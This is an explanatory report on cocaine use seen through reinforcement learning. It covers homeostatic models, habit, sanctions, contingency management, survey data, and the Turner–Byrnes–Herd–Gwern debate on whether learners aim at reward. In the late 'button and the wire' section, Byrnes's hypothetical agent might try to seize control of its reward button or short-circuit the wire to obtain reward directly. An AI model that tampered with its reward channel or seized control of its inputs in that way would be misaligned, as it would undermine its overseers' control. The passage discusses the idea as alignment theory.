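*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) explains increasing drug use without a false prediction error. In its model, cocaine is a little like food. The brain tries to keep an internal variable, probably related to dopamine in the striatum, near a set-point, and a dose is rewarding to the extent that it brings the variable closer to that point.

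For example, suppose the set-point is 10, the variable is at 4, and each dose raises the variable by 5. The first dose cuts the gap from 6 to 1, a reward of 5. An immediate second dose would overshoot to 14 and widen the gap to 4, a reward of −3, so the user waits. But each dose also raises the set-point slightly, and the set-point falls back only slowly during abstinence. Once the set-point reaches 20, the second dose also gives a reward of 5.

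In Redish's model, the user overestimates what cocaine will give them. In the set-point model, the user can estimate the reward from each dose correctly and still go wrong by ignoring what the dose does to the set-point. The harm comes from a growing need, much as it comes from the stock of past use in Becker and Murphy's theory. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) combines the two approaches by adding a rising threshold for reward to Redish's equations, which helps explain why animals become more impulsive about other rewards after long exposure to cocaine.

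Keramati and colleagues' model reproduces the results of a well-known experiment on rats. Rats that can get cocaine for one hour a day keep their intake low and steady, but rats that can get it for six hours gradually increase theirs, to a level 200% higher. In the simulations, the set-point recovers during 23 hours without cocaine but not during 18.

Keramati and colleagues also tested a new prediction of the model on 21 rats. Each dose contained 1 mg of cocaine in the first hour and 0.125 mg in the second. A rat that takes a dose whenever its level drops below a fixed threshold should simply press the lever more often after the change, but a rat that expects the old dose will wait too long, find that the new dose isn't enough and press in a burst to catch up. The first two gaps between doses after the change were shorter than the later ones, so the rats seem to have been predicting what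 each dose would do.

Unlike Redish's model, this one implies that cocaine should be rewarding to people who have never taken it only if they already have a deficit, because a first dose is worth nothing when the internal variable is at its set-point. Keramati and colleagues accept this and describe their work as a model of vulnerable people, not of the "resilient majority".

Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine, which is a difficulty for this argument. Keramati and colleagues suspect that bare cages leave the animals under-stimulated. They cite an experiment in which rats in a large shared enclosure drank much less morphine than rats living alone. They also admit that nobody can currently measure this deficit except by observing the drug-taking it is supposed to explain. Until somebody can measure it independently, the claim that non-users lack the deficit is close to circular.

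### Wanting, liking and habit

Redish's ever-growing value resembles wanting a drug, which the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish from liking it. They studied the faces rats make when tasting something pleasant or disgusting. Changing the rats' dopamine affected how strongly a reward reinforced behaviour but not their expressions of pleasure, whereas changing their opioid signals did alter the expressions. On this view, a drug that raises dopamine can make a person want it more and more without giving any more pleasure. Redish thinks a learned value is closer to wanting than to liking.

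If a user wants cocaine more while enjoying it less, this shows only that they pursue more pleasure than they get. It means they overestimate the drug's reward only if reward tracks pleasure. Dopamine doesn't explain everything about a drug's appeal, either. According to *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)*, models that rely on it alone can hardly explain why both rats and humans appraise heroin and cocaine so differently.

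A person acting out of habit doesn't look ahead, so the drug has no prediction to distort. In 2016 Karen Ersche and colleagues looked for such habits in 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 people with no history of chronic drug or alcohol abuse. Participants first learned which responses to pictures of animals earned points towards a money reward. The experimenters then told them that some of the pictures no longer earned anything. The cocaine users kept responding to those pictures more than the comparison group did, while both groups responded about equally to the pictures that still earned points. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* reproduces the paper with explanatory notes.

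In another task, participants could avoid an electric shock to the wrist by pressing a pedal in time. The cocaine users avoided fewer shocks than the comparison group, even after long practice. Yet the two groups' skin responses to the warning signals were no different, which suggests that the cocaine users had learned equally well that a shock was coming. This result is hard to explain by poor prediction alone, because they apparently foresaw the harm and still did less to avoid it.

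Cocaine addiction explained only about 13% of the variation in habits and 9% of the variation in avoidance. When the experimenters also included factors such as how well people had learned the task and how stressful their lives had been, they could explain 31% of the variation in habits. Differences in learning and stress could both predate the cocaine use. A later paper, *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation*, suggests that poor learning matters less than Ersche and colleagues thought.

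Keramati and colleagues doubt that habit explains much of addiction. A rat acting on habit should keep pressing the lever after it has had enough and then stop for too long, because habits don't adjust from moment to moment. But rats space their doses evenly. People also have to make elaborate plans to buy illegal drugs, and Redish agrees that someone who robs a shop for drug money is not acting on a well-practised habit. Habit may still explain why a user smokes or snorts a drug without thinking once it is on the table.

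### Learning too little from bad outcomes

Unlike Redish, Schultz thinks a dose that the user fully expects should cause no prediction error, because the lasting rise in background dopamine does not closely resemble a brief pulse. He thinks a drug's value rises instead because the drug enlarges the response to good surprises and blunts the response to bad ones, as described earlier.

The blunting has some experimental support. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* describes animals' choices with two learning rates, one for wins and one for losses. Cocaine and amphetamine strongly reduced the rate for losses and did not affect the rate for wins. An imbalance like this can make a learner greatly overvalue an action. Suppose an action brings +10 half the time and −10 the other half. A learner with equal rates comes to value it at about 0,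 the correct value. With a rate of 0.4 for wins and 0.1 for losses, the value settles at around +6.

A crash comes after the drug has worn off, so how well users learn at that stage also matters. Zhukovsky, Puaud and colleagues (2019) found in *Withdrawal from escalated cocaine self-administration impairs reversal learning* that withdrawal after escalating use disrupted the effects of negative feedback on rats. A person withdrawing after escalating use might likewise learn much less from the week after the high than from the high itself.

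In a 2023 brain-imaging study in *Neuron*, Anna Konova and colleagues looked for weakened learning signals in people. The participants with an addiction had used cocaine for an average of 18 years, according to the Rutgers news release *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles to Evaluate Which Behaviors Will Be*. They and people who had never used cocaine played simple games for small sums of money, choosing between a certain payment and a gamble. The cocaine users gambled more, and their brains responded less when a gamble unexpectedly paid off or failed.

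Mount Sinai's *Dysregulation of the Brain's Reward Learning System Is Identified by Scientists* (2023) reports that people with cocaine addiction generally had intact expectations of reward. If so, they may have trouble revising outdated predictions. Someone whose first evenings on cocaine were wonderful could keep expecting the same long after the evenings had stopped being wonderful.

In Redish's model, the drug adds to prediction errors, whereas Konova and colleagues found weaker ones. The two are compatible because the participants in the scanner were winning money, not taking cocaine. The drug could produce its own prediction error while long-term use weakens the response to other rewards.

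Konova and colleagues scanned each person at only one point in time, and they acknowledge that this can't show what caused the difference. The weak responses may have been there before the first use, in which case what looks like damage from cocaine would be one reason some people start using it. To find out, researchers would have to scan people before any of them had tried the drug and then follow them for years.

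## How social sanctions correct the error

Someone who gives cocaine's harms only half their weight will take the drug even though it reduces their total reward. Other people can change that choice, without improving the person's predictions, by adding a penalty that comes sooner than the drug's own harms and is more certain and easier to picture. Such a penalty is called a *social sanction*, and it can be anything from a friend's disappointment to a prison sentence. On the total-reward account, sanctions help explain why most people avoid cocaine even though they predict its harms poorly.

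### Disapproval, warnings and personal rules

Disapproval can directly reduce total reward by adding negative reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, stresses that being liked or admired is rewarding in itself. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes a built-in reward function that makes pain bad, eating when hungry good, and dozens of other things good or bad. It includes an "Approval Reward". If he is right, a student who takes cocaine and sees that a friend disapproves loses reward immediately, without having to think about health or exams.

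The mechanism is more speculative. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes attributes compassion, spite and much of people's norm-following to one brain circuit, but the cell groups at its centre are still hypothetical. The more general claim, that company is rewarding, is safer. *Social cognition in cocaine addiction* (Verdejo-Garcia, 2014) calls social bonding "powerfully rewarding".

Warnings, by contrast, can correct the estimate itself, because they pass on what happened to other people. In the earlier case where one user in ten develops a habit, a person who judged by three users would usually see no harm, but a good survey of thousands would bring their estimate close to the true average of −20. But people can believe a warning and still not act on it. *Basics of Human Reinforcement* (Alexander, 2011) suggests that medical advice can link smoking to cancer in someone's mind through thought alone,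 but that the link is too weak to motivate them much.

People can also bind themselves with personal rules. According to Ainslie, a rule against an activity gains force when people experience it as a belief, for instance that the activity will corrupt or contaminate them. He thinks modern societies have cultivated the belief that drug use regularly leads to addiction and have pressed scientists to support it. His example is the outcry over a Rand study of the roughly one-sixth of recovering alcoholics who successfully return to controlled drinking.

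A rule of this kind can counteract the preference reversal described earlier. The person with k = 0.1 gave cocaine a net value of +8.0 once the party had begun. If they treat tonight as an exception, they take it. If they believe tonight's choice also determines what they will do at the next six monthly parties, they refuse, because each later use, valued from tonight, is worth between −2.0 and −0.9, and the total for all seven is about −0.4. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players are the same person at different parties. In that game, each player gains by cheating today but loses the other's cooperation later.

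The belief that supports the rule exaggerates the danger. Drug Policy Facts quotes an earlier Monitoring the Future report on crack, the smokable form of cocaine, which newspapers had described as instantly addictive. In 1994 and 1995, about 3% of American high school seniors had tried crack, but only about 1% had used it in the past 30 days. The report concluded that most of those who tried it did not keep using it.

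An exaggerated belief can still produce the right decision. Someone who thinks every user develops the habit that reduces total reward by 600 expects 40 − 600 = −560 from cocaine. This is far below the correct figure of −20, but both are negative, so the person still avoids the drug. The careful person who asks three friends will probably estimate +40 and take it. However, someone who has used cocaine once without disaster has evidence against the exaggerated belief, and may well stop trusting more accurate warnings too.

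### How large a sanction must be

In the example of a single use, the person who counts only half of the 60-unit loss expects a total of +10. A sanction that is sure to follow on the same day will stop them if it is larger than 10 units. If they have only a 20% chance of getting caught, the sanction must be larger than 50 units, because on average they expect to suffer a fifth of it.

The person with a daily discount factor of 0.95 expected +3.4 from the same use. A sanction stops them if

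p × γᵈ × s > 3.4

where p is the chance that the sanction happens, d is the number of days before it happens and s is its size. The table gives the smallest sanction that would work:

| When the sanction comes | If it is certain | If the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 3.4 | 17 |
| A week later | 4.9 | 25 |
| 30 days later | 16 | 80 |
| 90 days later | 347 | about 1,740 |

The disappointment of a friend who is already in the room belongs in the top row of the table, under "certain". A court case that might follow in three months belongs at the bottom right and would have to be about 500 times as bad to have the same effect. Late or unlikely sanctions therefore fail to deter people for the same reason that the drug's own harms do. This may be why Chaloupka, Grossman and Tauras found that fines for possession would have to rise enormously to make much difference.

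Vividness matters as well. Under Herd's method, a person who pictures the rush (+40) and one flat day (−3) gets an average of +18.5. If they also picture their mother finding out, the average becomes negative if that scene scores below −37. The scene might last ten minutes, but it carries as much weight in the average as the whole flat day.

Sanctions can also stop people who aren't making a mistake. In the earlier case of the user who lost only 1.5 units a day, the true total was +10. A sanction of 12 that was certain to follow would stop that person too, by making cocaine a worse choice for them. Evidence that sanctions reduce drug use therefore supports the idea that people respond to penalties that are near and certain, but it doesn't show that they were misjudging the drug beforehand.

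### Small rewards for staying off cocaine

The best evidence on cocaine comes from *contingency management*, a treatment in which clinics reward patients for drug-free urine samples. A patient who uses cocaine loses the reward within days, so the treatment acts much like a sanction.

The rewards are small. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* describes a scheme in which the first clean sample earned a voucher worth $2.50, and the value rose with further clean samples to $16.50 by the end of the first month. In schemes that used prize draws, a clean sample typically had a 68% chance of winning a prize worth about $1 and a 0.4% chance of winning one worth about $100.

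A voucher scheme can make a single lapse expensive. *Contingency management is effective in promoting abstinence and retention in treatment* reports a Brazilian trial with crack users who had previously responded poorly to treatment. Patients gave samples three times a week for 12 weeks. Vouchers started at about $1.25, rose by about $0.50 for each consecutive clean sample to a maximum of $5, and fell back to $1.25 after a positive or missing one. Three clean samples in a week earned another $5. Late in the programme, a single lapse would cost about $26, including the lost bonus and the smaller vouchers earned before returning to the top rate. Patients could exchange a voucher for goods immediately after the test.

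*Comparison of Treatments for Cocaine Use Disorder Among Adults* (Bentzley, Han and colleagues, 2021) combined 157 clinical trials covering 15,842 participants, who had used cocaine for nearly 12 years on average. It sorted the treatments into 11 categories, including psychotherapy, antidepressants and placebo. Contingency management roughly doubled the odds of a clean test at the end of treatment (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.80). If a quarter of patients would otherwise have tested clean, that would raise the share to about 42%. It was the only treatment with a statistically significant effect in every version of the analysis. Psychotherapy, which 330 of the 402 treatment groups received in some form, had no significant effect in any version.

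Years of harm to their health and finances had not been enough to make these patients stop, but a voucher worth perhaps the price of a lunch made a difference. The arithmetic predicts this for people who give little weight to distant consequences.

However, Bentzley and colleagues counted only tests taken during treatment. If the vouchers corrected patients' estimates of cocaine, the effect should last after the payments stop. If they only added another reward to the total, it should fade. The review *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction* lists one trial of 14 people who used several drugs. Those who earned rewards stayed abstinent for up to 8.4 weeks on average, compared with one week in the comparison group. Five of them relapsed after the rewards ended, mostly within a week. The trial was far too small to settle the matter,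 but its result fits a temporary change in total reward better than a lasting correction.

### Swift and certain penalties

Courts have tried the same approach with punishment. South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme requires people arrested for or convicted of alcohol-related offences to stop drinking and either take a breath test twice a day or wear a bracelet that detects alcohol. *Criminal Deterrence* (Kilmer and Midgette, 2020) reports that anyone who fails or misses a test typically spends a night or two in jail. The Stanford Network on Addiction Policy compares the programme to an electric fence, because the punishment is swift and certain but not severe.

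Between 2005 and 2010, more than 17,000 participants took about 3.7 million breath tests and passed over 99% of them, according to RAND's *24/7 South Dakota Sobriety Program Q&A*. That pass rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a 1% failure rate would still mean about two failures per participant. But many participants had been arrested repeatedly for drunk driving, and they stayed sober through most mornings and evenings for months.

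*Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations* (Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues, 2013) compared changes in counties that adopted the programme with changes in counties that had not. Repeat drunk-driving arrests fell by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9%. A later study by Kilmer and Midgette used individual records. It covered 16,513 people with a second or third drunk-driving arrest, and participants committed less crime in the 12 months after the arrest, according to RAND's *Frequent Alcohol Testing Lowers the Likelihood Offenders Will Be Rearrested* (2020). Neither study assigned people to the programme at random, so some of the difference could have other causes.

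Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) applied similar methods, including frequent drug tests, to people on probation. For the original randomised trial of 503 people, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance lists 72% fewer positive drug tests, 55% fewer new arrests and 53% fewer revocations of probation. By 2015, courts in 28 states were using HOPE or something like it, according to Straight Talk on Evidence.

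A larger trial then failed to repeat the main result. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016), in *Is Swift, Certain, and Fair an Effective Supervision Strategy?*, randomly assigned more than 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or to ordinary probation. HOPE did not significantly reduce arrests, and at two sites more people on HOPE than on ordinary probation had their probation revoked. Poor execution is unlikely to explain these results, since the researchers rated how well the sites ran the programme as very good to excellent. They concluded that HOPE was unlikely to bring better outcomes and lower costs for most moderate- to high-risk probationers.

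Arrests are the wrong measure of whether penalties reduce cocaine use, though. The US National Institute of Justice, which funded the larger trial, reports that HOPE reduced drug use six and 12 months after people enrolled. People can use drugs less and still get arrested for other things. So the failed replication counts heavily against HOPE as a way to reduce crime, but much less against the claim that a prompt penalty reduces drug use.

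Penalties may also work less well on people who are already addicted. In Ersche and colleagues' experiment, cocaine users avoided fewer electric shocks than the comparison group, even though a shock is about as swift and certain as a punishment can be. Prompt rewards may therefore work better for them than prompt penalties. People who have never used cocaine don't have this problem, and theirs is the behaviour this report is trying to explain.

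### Perceived risk and disapproval among American students

Most non-users never encounter a voucher scheme or a drug court, so the relevant sanctions for them are warnings and other people's opinions. The Monitoring the Future survey has tracked these for 50 years. *National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025* (Miech, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) claims that perceived risk and disapproval are important determinants of trends in drug use.

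Cocaine use among students fell in the late 1980s as more of them came to see the drug as risky. Monitoring the Future (2025) asks students in their final year of school whether people who try cocaine once or twice run a great risk of harming themselves. The share who thought so fell from 43% in 1975 to 31% in 1980, while cocaine use rose rapidly. It was still only 34% in 1986 but jumped to 48% in 1987, when the survey recorded its first significant fall in use. By 1990 the share had reached 59%, and use had kept falling sharply.

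The survey's researchers attribute the jump to heavy media coverage, campaigns against cocaine and the 1986 deaths of two famous athletes, Len Bias and Don Rogers. Early reports that Rogers had died after using cocaine for the first time made the story more powerful, though later reports contradicted them. The deaths added very little to what doctors knew about the average user, but they gave students an easily pictured example of harm that came within hours of the high. Use also followed beliefs about trying cocaine more closely than beliefs about using it regularly, which makes sense if students thought of a regular user as somebody else.

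Perceived risk also tends to change direction about a year before use does. It began to fall in 1992, and use rose from 3.1% of students that year to 6.2% in 1999. Disapproval usually changes in the same year as use, and the researchers suspect that perceived risk drives both. So the timing is better evidence for the effect of warnings than for the effect of disapproval. Some students may also disapprove of cocaine because they and their friends have stopped taking it.

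Cocaine use later fell even though students came to see the drug as less risky. In 1999, 52% of students saw great risk in trying cocaine and 6.2% had used it in the past year. In 2025, 47% saw great risk and 1.4% had used it in the past year, up from 0.9% the year before, according to InsideHook's *A Long-Running Study Found an Alarming Trend in Teen Drug Use*. Disapproval can't explain the fall either, because the share of students who disapprove of trying cocaine has stayed near 90% in almost every year since 1988. LSD use also fell while students came to see it as less risky, and misuse of prescription opioids fell from 9% to 2% after 2011 without a matching change in perceived risk. Monitoring the Future's researchers point to reduced availability in both cases. The late 1980s are good evidence that a frightening warning can reduce cocaine use, but something else must explain much of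 the low level today.

The survey also measures whether students disapprove, which is different from whether they fear disapproval. Still, 91% disapprove of trying cocaine, so if a student took it in front of three random classmates, at least one of them would almost certainly disapprove. But people choose their friends, and a user's friends are much less likely to object.

### Disapproval that does not follow harm

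If sanctions exist to correct people's mistakes about harmful drugs, disapproval should be strongest where the neglected harm is greatest. The 2025 answers from students in their final year don't fit this very well:

| Behaviour | See great risk | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Trying cocaine once or twice | 47% | 91% |
| Smoking a pack or more a day | 68% | 91% |
| Trying LSD once or twice | 26% | 79% |
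| One or two drinks nearly every day | 26% | 81% |
| Five or more drinks once or twice each weekend | 42% | 75% |

Students disapprove of trying cocaine once as widely as of smoking a pack a day, though far fewer think trying cocaine once is very risky. More students also disapprove of a daily drink or two than of weekend binges, although they rate the binges as more dangerous.

One reply is that disapproval should depend on the size of the error rather than the size of the harm. A hangover comes the next morning and is easy to remember, so drinkers learn about that harm themselves. Cocaine's worst harms come later and affect only some users, so other people have to correct more of the error. This is reasonable up to a point, but liver disease from drinking is as delayed as any harm from cocaine, and weekend binges are still less disreputable than cocaine use.

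History and law explain the pattern at least as well. In 1975, only 68% of students disapproved of smoking a pack a day. Monitoring the Future's researchers think that tobacco advertising and smoking in films slowed the rise in disapproval. They also think that higher minimum drinking ages helped turn students against even trying alcohol, which 16% disapproved of in 1981 and 32% in 2025. Laws and marketing can evidently affect what people disapprove of. Disapproval of cocaine may push people towards more total reward, but a society can just as easily disapprove of something harmless.

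### When stigma makes a drug more attractive

A sanction works only while the person has something to lose. Suppose an evening with friends is worth 10 to someone and an evening on cocaine is worth 14. If the friends' disapproval lowers the value of the cocaine evening to 9, the person stays off the drug. But if the friends cut the person off for good after a first lapse, an evening without cocaine might be worth only 3. Nobody is left to disapprove, so the cocaine evening is worth 14 again, and its advantage is now 11, compared with 4 before any sanction.

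*Stigma* is disapproval of a person that persists whatever they do next. It can make people lose jobs and friendships, which are the rewards that compete most directly with a drug. Verdejo-Garcia notes that cocaine addiction and social isolation occur together, though this doesn't establish which causes the other. Company does seem able to compete with cocaine, since most rats and mice come to prefer places they associate with a companion, according to an Oxford University Press textbook supplement.

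Fear of stigma may still keep many people from starting, so stigma could reduce the number of users while making it harder for the remaining users to stop. The treatment schemes avoid the second effect because their penalties are temporary. A patient who fails a test on Monday can earn a voucher on Wednesday, and a drinker who spends a night in jail can pass the next breath test.

### Refusing when nobody would know

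Many people would presumably turn down cocaine even if they were alone in a hotel room and no one could find out. There seem to be no good figures on how many, but if the number is large, fear of getting caught can't fully explain why people avoid it.

This objection does not apply to warnings, because the drug is just as dangerous in private. It does not apply to personal rules either. Someone who believes that tonight's choice determines the next six has a reason to refuse whether or not anyone is watching, and they will know if they break the rule.

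The argument from disapproval also assumes that people internalize other people's reactions. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms through which people learn social rules, follow them and punish others who break them. Much of this seems to happen quickly and automatically. Someone who grew up among people who despised cocaine might feel a moment of shame at the thought of taking it, even when alone.

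A defender of total reward can count that shame as a negative reward, but this makes the account harder to test, just as counting worry about risk did. It also changes the explanation, because the shame comes while the person is thinking about cocaine, before they have predicted any punishment or added up any rewards. Someone who refuses out of shame has learned to dislike the idea of taking cocaine, and would still dislike it if they were sure nobody would punish them.

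## The view that learned values, not reward, make people refuse

On the rival account, people usually refuse cocaine because they dislike the idea of taking it, and they dislike the idea because cocaine threatens things they have learned to value. Past reward explains why they value those things, but they don't add up future reward when they choose.

### How reward produces values

Turner argues for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, and he thinks those thoughts are mostly about the world. He imagines a robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin and happens to work in a room with blue walls. Nobody expects it to start tidying up in order to see a blue wall. Turner thinks it would be just as odd for the robot to start out tidying up in order to get reward.

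The comparison isn't quite fair, because the wall stays blue whatever the robot does, while the reward arrives only when the robot bins rubbish. A learner that pays attention to the effects of its actions therefore has more reason to notice the reward than the wall's colour. Still, it can notice that the reward follows from an action without wanting the reward.

Turner argues that training can favour the agents that get the most reward without producing agents that aim at reward, though many people think it must produce them. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, and few people aim at that. He also points out that favouring reward means favouring everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training gives equal support to wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things.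 In the same way, a child who laughs with friends a thousand times gets reward each time, and this history fits a love of friends as well as it fits a love of reward. Cocaine is one of the few things about which these two loves would lead to different choices.

The outcome may then depend on which value came first. Turner weakly suspects that learners start to care about reward only after they care about other things. For example, a five-year-old loves her dog long before she hears of a reward system. When someone later offers her cocaine, she can predict that an addict would neglect the dog, so she refuses for the dog's sake. Suppose she also believes that the drug would bring her a net gain of 1,000 units of reward over her lifetime. Someone who maximises total reward would accept, but on Turner's account she can still refuse, because the extra reward would not help the dog.

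He doesn't claim this is true of everyone. Some people seem to care about reward for its own sake, and he expects most people to care about it a little.

### The learner who crosses the world

Turner uses the example of cocaine to argue against the idea that learners must end up aiming at reward. If an algorithm guaranteed that outcome, he says, it could force its owner to become a drug addict.

The algorithm in his example, value iteration, keeps a table with one estimate for every situation, all of them zero to begin with. In each round it replaces every estimate with

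V(s) ← the largest available r + γV(s′)

where s is the situation, r is the reward from an action, and s′ is the situation that the action leads to. Suppose that cocaine is on sale three days' travel away. Travel costs nothing, ordinary days count as zero and γ is 0.99 a day. Taking the drug brings 40 units and then 20 days at −3, as before. The estimates develop like this:

| Round | Taking the drug, at the dealer's door | Setting out, from home |
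|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 31.2 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 21.9 |
| 16 | −1.6 | 6.1 |
| 19 | −9.1 | 0 |
| 21 | −14.1 | 0 |

After four rounds, the value of the high has spread back to the learner's home, and the learner would pack a bag. But with each round, the learned value of being at the dealer's door also includes one more day of later losses. By round 16 walking away from the door has the higher value, and by round 19 the learner has no reason to leave home. The high has the larger effect in the early rounds only because it comes before the losses.

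So the earlier reply to Turner holds up, and the learner makes the trip only if using the drug gives more total reward than not using it. But impatient learners are still a problem for this reply. With a γ of 0.95 a day, one use was worth +3.4. Three days' travel reduces this to about +2.9, which is still positive, so under value iteration every such learner would make the trip. It would be surprising if every impatient person with three free days did the same.

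Turner's own answer is that no sensible learner explores by trying every action at least once, because doing so would soon kill it. A learner that doesn't try everything may never try a drug.

That explanation works for someone who learns only by trying things. Value iteration, however, calculates values from a complete description of what each action leads to, without any trials. People have a rough description of this kind for cocaine, from friends, films and school. Their lack of experience explains why they have no habit of taking the drug, but not why they aren't tempted by what they have heard.

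### Which values judge the first use

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) disputes the idea that researchers already know how to make powerful reinforcement learning agents care about human welfare. In the discussion that followed, a reader asked how a brain that learns from reward could ever turn down a drug.

Byrnes replied that a person's value function changes only when they take the drug. Until then, they use their old value function to judge whether taking it is a good plan. Someone can therefore understand exactly how a drug works without getting hooked on it.

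Suppose a woman's value function assigns −5 to an evening on cocaine, because she associates it with losing control and with the look on her mother's face. She knows that the high would give her a reward of 40 and that her learning rate is 0.5, so she can work out that one use would raise the value to −5 + 0.5 × 45 = 17.5. But she chooses using her current value of −5. Similarly, a lifelong Liverpool supporter might be sure that ten years in Manchester would turn him into a United fan, but that wouldn't make him want United to win on Saturday.

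A total-reward theorist will object that the −5 is a bad estimate. A value function is supposed to estimate total reward, so if the woman knows of a reward that hers leaves out, she ought to correct the estimate. But if the −5 already includes the later harms, she is refusing because of total reward.

Byrnes doubts that brains contain any discounted sum of future rewards. In his picture, an idea comes to mind and seems good or bad, and the person acts on it if it seems good enough. For example, the idea of going to a sweet shop brings up the thought of eating sweets. That thought is attractive because it has often come just before a reward, so the person goes. They may also predict how they will feel in the shop, but they don't have to. Similarly, the idea of cocaine might bring up the thought of a cousin who lost his flat, and seem bad straight away.

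On this view, what someone cares about before encountering the drug matters a great deal. A baby has few other values to weigh against cocaine, so Turner concludes that parents should keep it away from their children until the children can foresee addiction.

Byrnes goes too far when he adds that anyone who tries such a drug will want to do it again. Most living Americans who have tried cocaine didn't use it in the past year. Many of them may well have wanted to use it again, but most evidently wanted other things more. In the example, the drug's new value of 17.5 is still lower than the value of 20 for an evening with friends. Old values can therefore survive a first use, which supports the learned-values account. But this also means that the value function before the first use can't be the whole explanation.

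### The button and the wire

Byrnes uses a second example to explain how an agent could know where its reward comes from and still not pursue it directly. An agent gets +1 reward whenever somebody presses a big red button on the wall. It will probably come to want people to press the button, and it may even try to seize control of it. The agent could get the same reward by breaking open the wall and short-circuiting the wire that runs from the button. If it did this once, it would want to do it again, but it has no particular reason to do it the first time.

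In Byrnes's telling, the agent understands the wiring. It has a drawer full of similar buttons in the basement and wires them up for its own projects. It leaves the wire alone because it thinks pressing the real button is the best thing in the world. Short-circuiting the wire would destroy that, and would also make the agent stop caring about the button. Byrnes insists that the agent isn't making a mistake, because wanting the button pressed is a preference, which no fact about the wiring could show to be false.

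For a person, the button might be dinner with friends, and the wire would be the dopamine system that cocaine acts on. Someone who enjoys the dinners doesn't automatically want to take cocaine.

A reader of Byrnes thought this view was too fragile, because it doesn't explain why the agent would stop at valuing the button. A very stupid agent would be happy with a video of the button being pressed. A slightly cleverer one would want the real button, and an even cleverer one might realise that the wire is what matters.

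Byrnes replied that the agent keeps learning. It gets no reward after the video, so it concludes that the video isn't the real thing. He compared this to a woman who has always loved jazz, but who puts some on while she is depressed, finds that she doesn't enjoy it and turns it off.

This reply deals with the video but not the wire, because short-circuiting the wire does bring reward. An agent that learns from experience would learn to like short-circuiting it if it tried, so its only protection is not trying. People also readily accept substitutes when these are rewarding. A lonely man may watch a sitcom about a group of friends every night, knowing that they are actors. The button example shows that refusing a direct route to reward is coherent, but it doesn't show how often people refuse.

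### People plan ahead

Seth Herd thinks that people do aim at reward but estimate it badly, and he doubts that Turner's argument applies to people. In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay explaining that it is about model-free policy gradient methods, which simply make rewarded actions more likely. People look ahead, at least when a decision is important, so Herd thinks the argument doesn't cover them.

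Turner had considered this objection in the essay. He thought that his main lessons would also apply to learners that plan, but that planning would affect which values they acquire.

Herd and Turner disagree about how people evaluate the futures they imagine when they plan. Suppose someone offers a woman cocaine the night before she gives a talk. She pictures herself at nine the next morning, exhausted, with her boss in the front row. Herd would say she rates this scene by how unpleasant it would be, while Turner would say she cares about the talk. Both would expect her to refuse. She probably couldn't tell you which of them was right, and the fact that she plans doesn't show it either.

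Some planners do rate possible futures by reward. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess, compares moves mainly by its estimate of how likely they are to win, and winning earns its reward. But it cannot get the reward without winning, so it never faces the choice that would distinguish a reward optimiser from an agent that just wants to win.

Self-sacrifice is a better test, and Herd raises it himself. People sometimes make choices that get them killed, after which they can receive no reward. He agrees that these people seem to be pursuing what has rewarded them in the past, such as the safety of people they love. He explains their choices by the rough averaging described earlier, in which a loved one's suffering would stand out.

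Another of Byrnes's readers raised the case of a captured revolutionary who lets his torturers kill him rather than give up a secret. The reader suspects that evolution made some values resistant to change once people have learned them. Byrnes's simpler explanation is that the pain is a negative reward, the thought of his comrades' admiration is a positive one, and the prisoner does whatever seems more motivating at the time. If so, a very large reward from that thought can outweigh the loss of every later reward. That is hard to describe as maximising total reward, even if reward is involved at every step.

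Herd admits that he knows of no research that directly tests whether people aim at reward, and that he isn't sure how anyone would test it.

### A model-free trainer that produces a reward tracker

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that Turner's conclusion can fail even for the model-free methods it was meant to cover. His example is a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two levers that give rewards at different rates.

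If you train a simple neural network on two levers, of which only the left one gives reward, using REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient method, it learns to pull the left lever every time. If you then stop the training and switch the levers so that only the right one gives reward, the network keeps pulling the left lever forever. This fits Turner's account well, because the network learned an action and repeats it whether or not it still brings reward.

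Suppose you train a network with a memory in the same way, but show it its own past rewards and keep switching the levers during training. If you then stop training and switch the levers again, the network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, before changing to the other one. It does this with no change in its connections, because during training it learned how to work out where the reward is.

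An example shows why the network might wait for about five failures. Suppose the good lever gives a reward three times in four, the bad lever gives one once in four, and there is a one in 100 chance that somebody has just switched them. The odds of a switch start at 1 to 99. A pull with no reward is three times as likely on the bad lever as on the good one, so each failure triples the odds. They are 81 to 99 after four failures, when staying is still the better choice, and 243 to 99 after five, when changing levers is better. Gwern adds that if the network could also see a label showing which lever is currently the good one, it would learn to change over without wasting a pull.

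This refutes any claim that model-free training can't produce an agent that tracks reward. Turner doesn't quite make that claim. He accepts that reward can become an agent's goal, but thinks this is unlikely and needs a specific explanation. Gwern provides one, which is that the levers kept switching, so reward was the only thing that stayed worth following.

Human lives are partly like this. Someone who gives up squash when it stops being fun and tries climbing instead is tracking reward, and so is the depressed woman who turns off the jazz. But friends and food stay rewarding for decades, and a learner who simply wants them does well without tracking reward.

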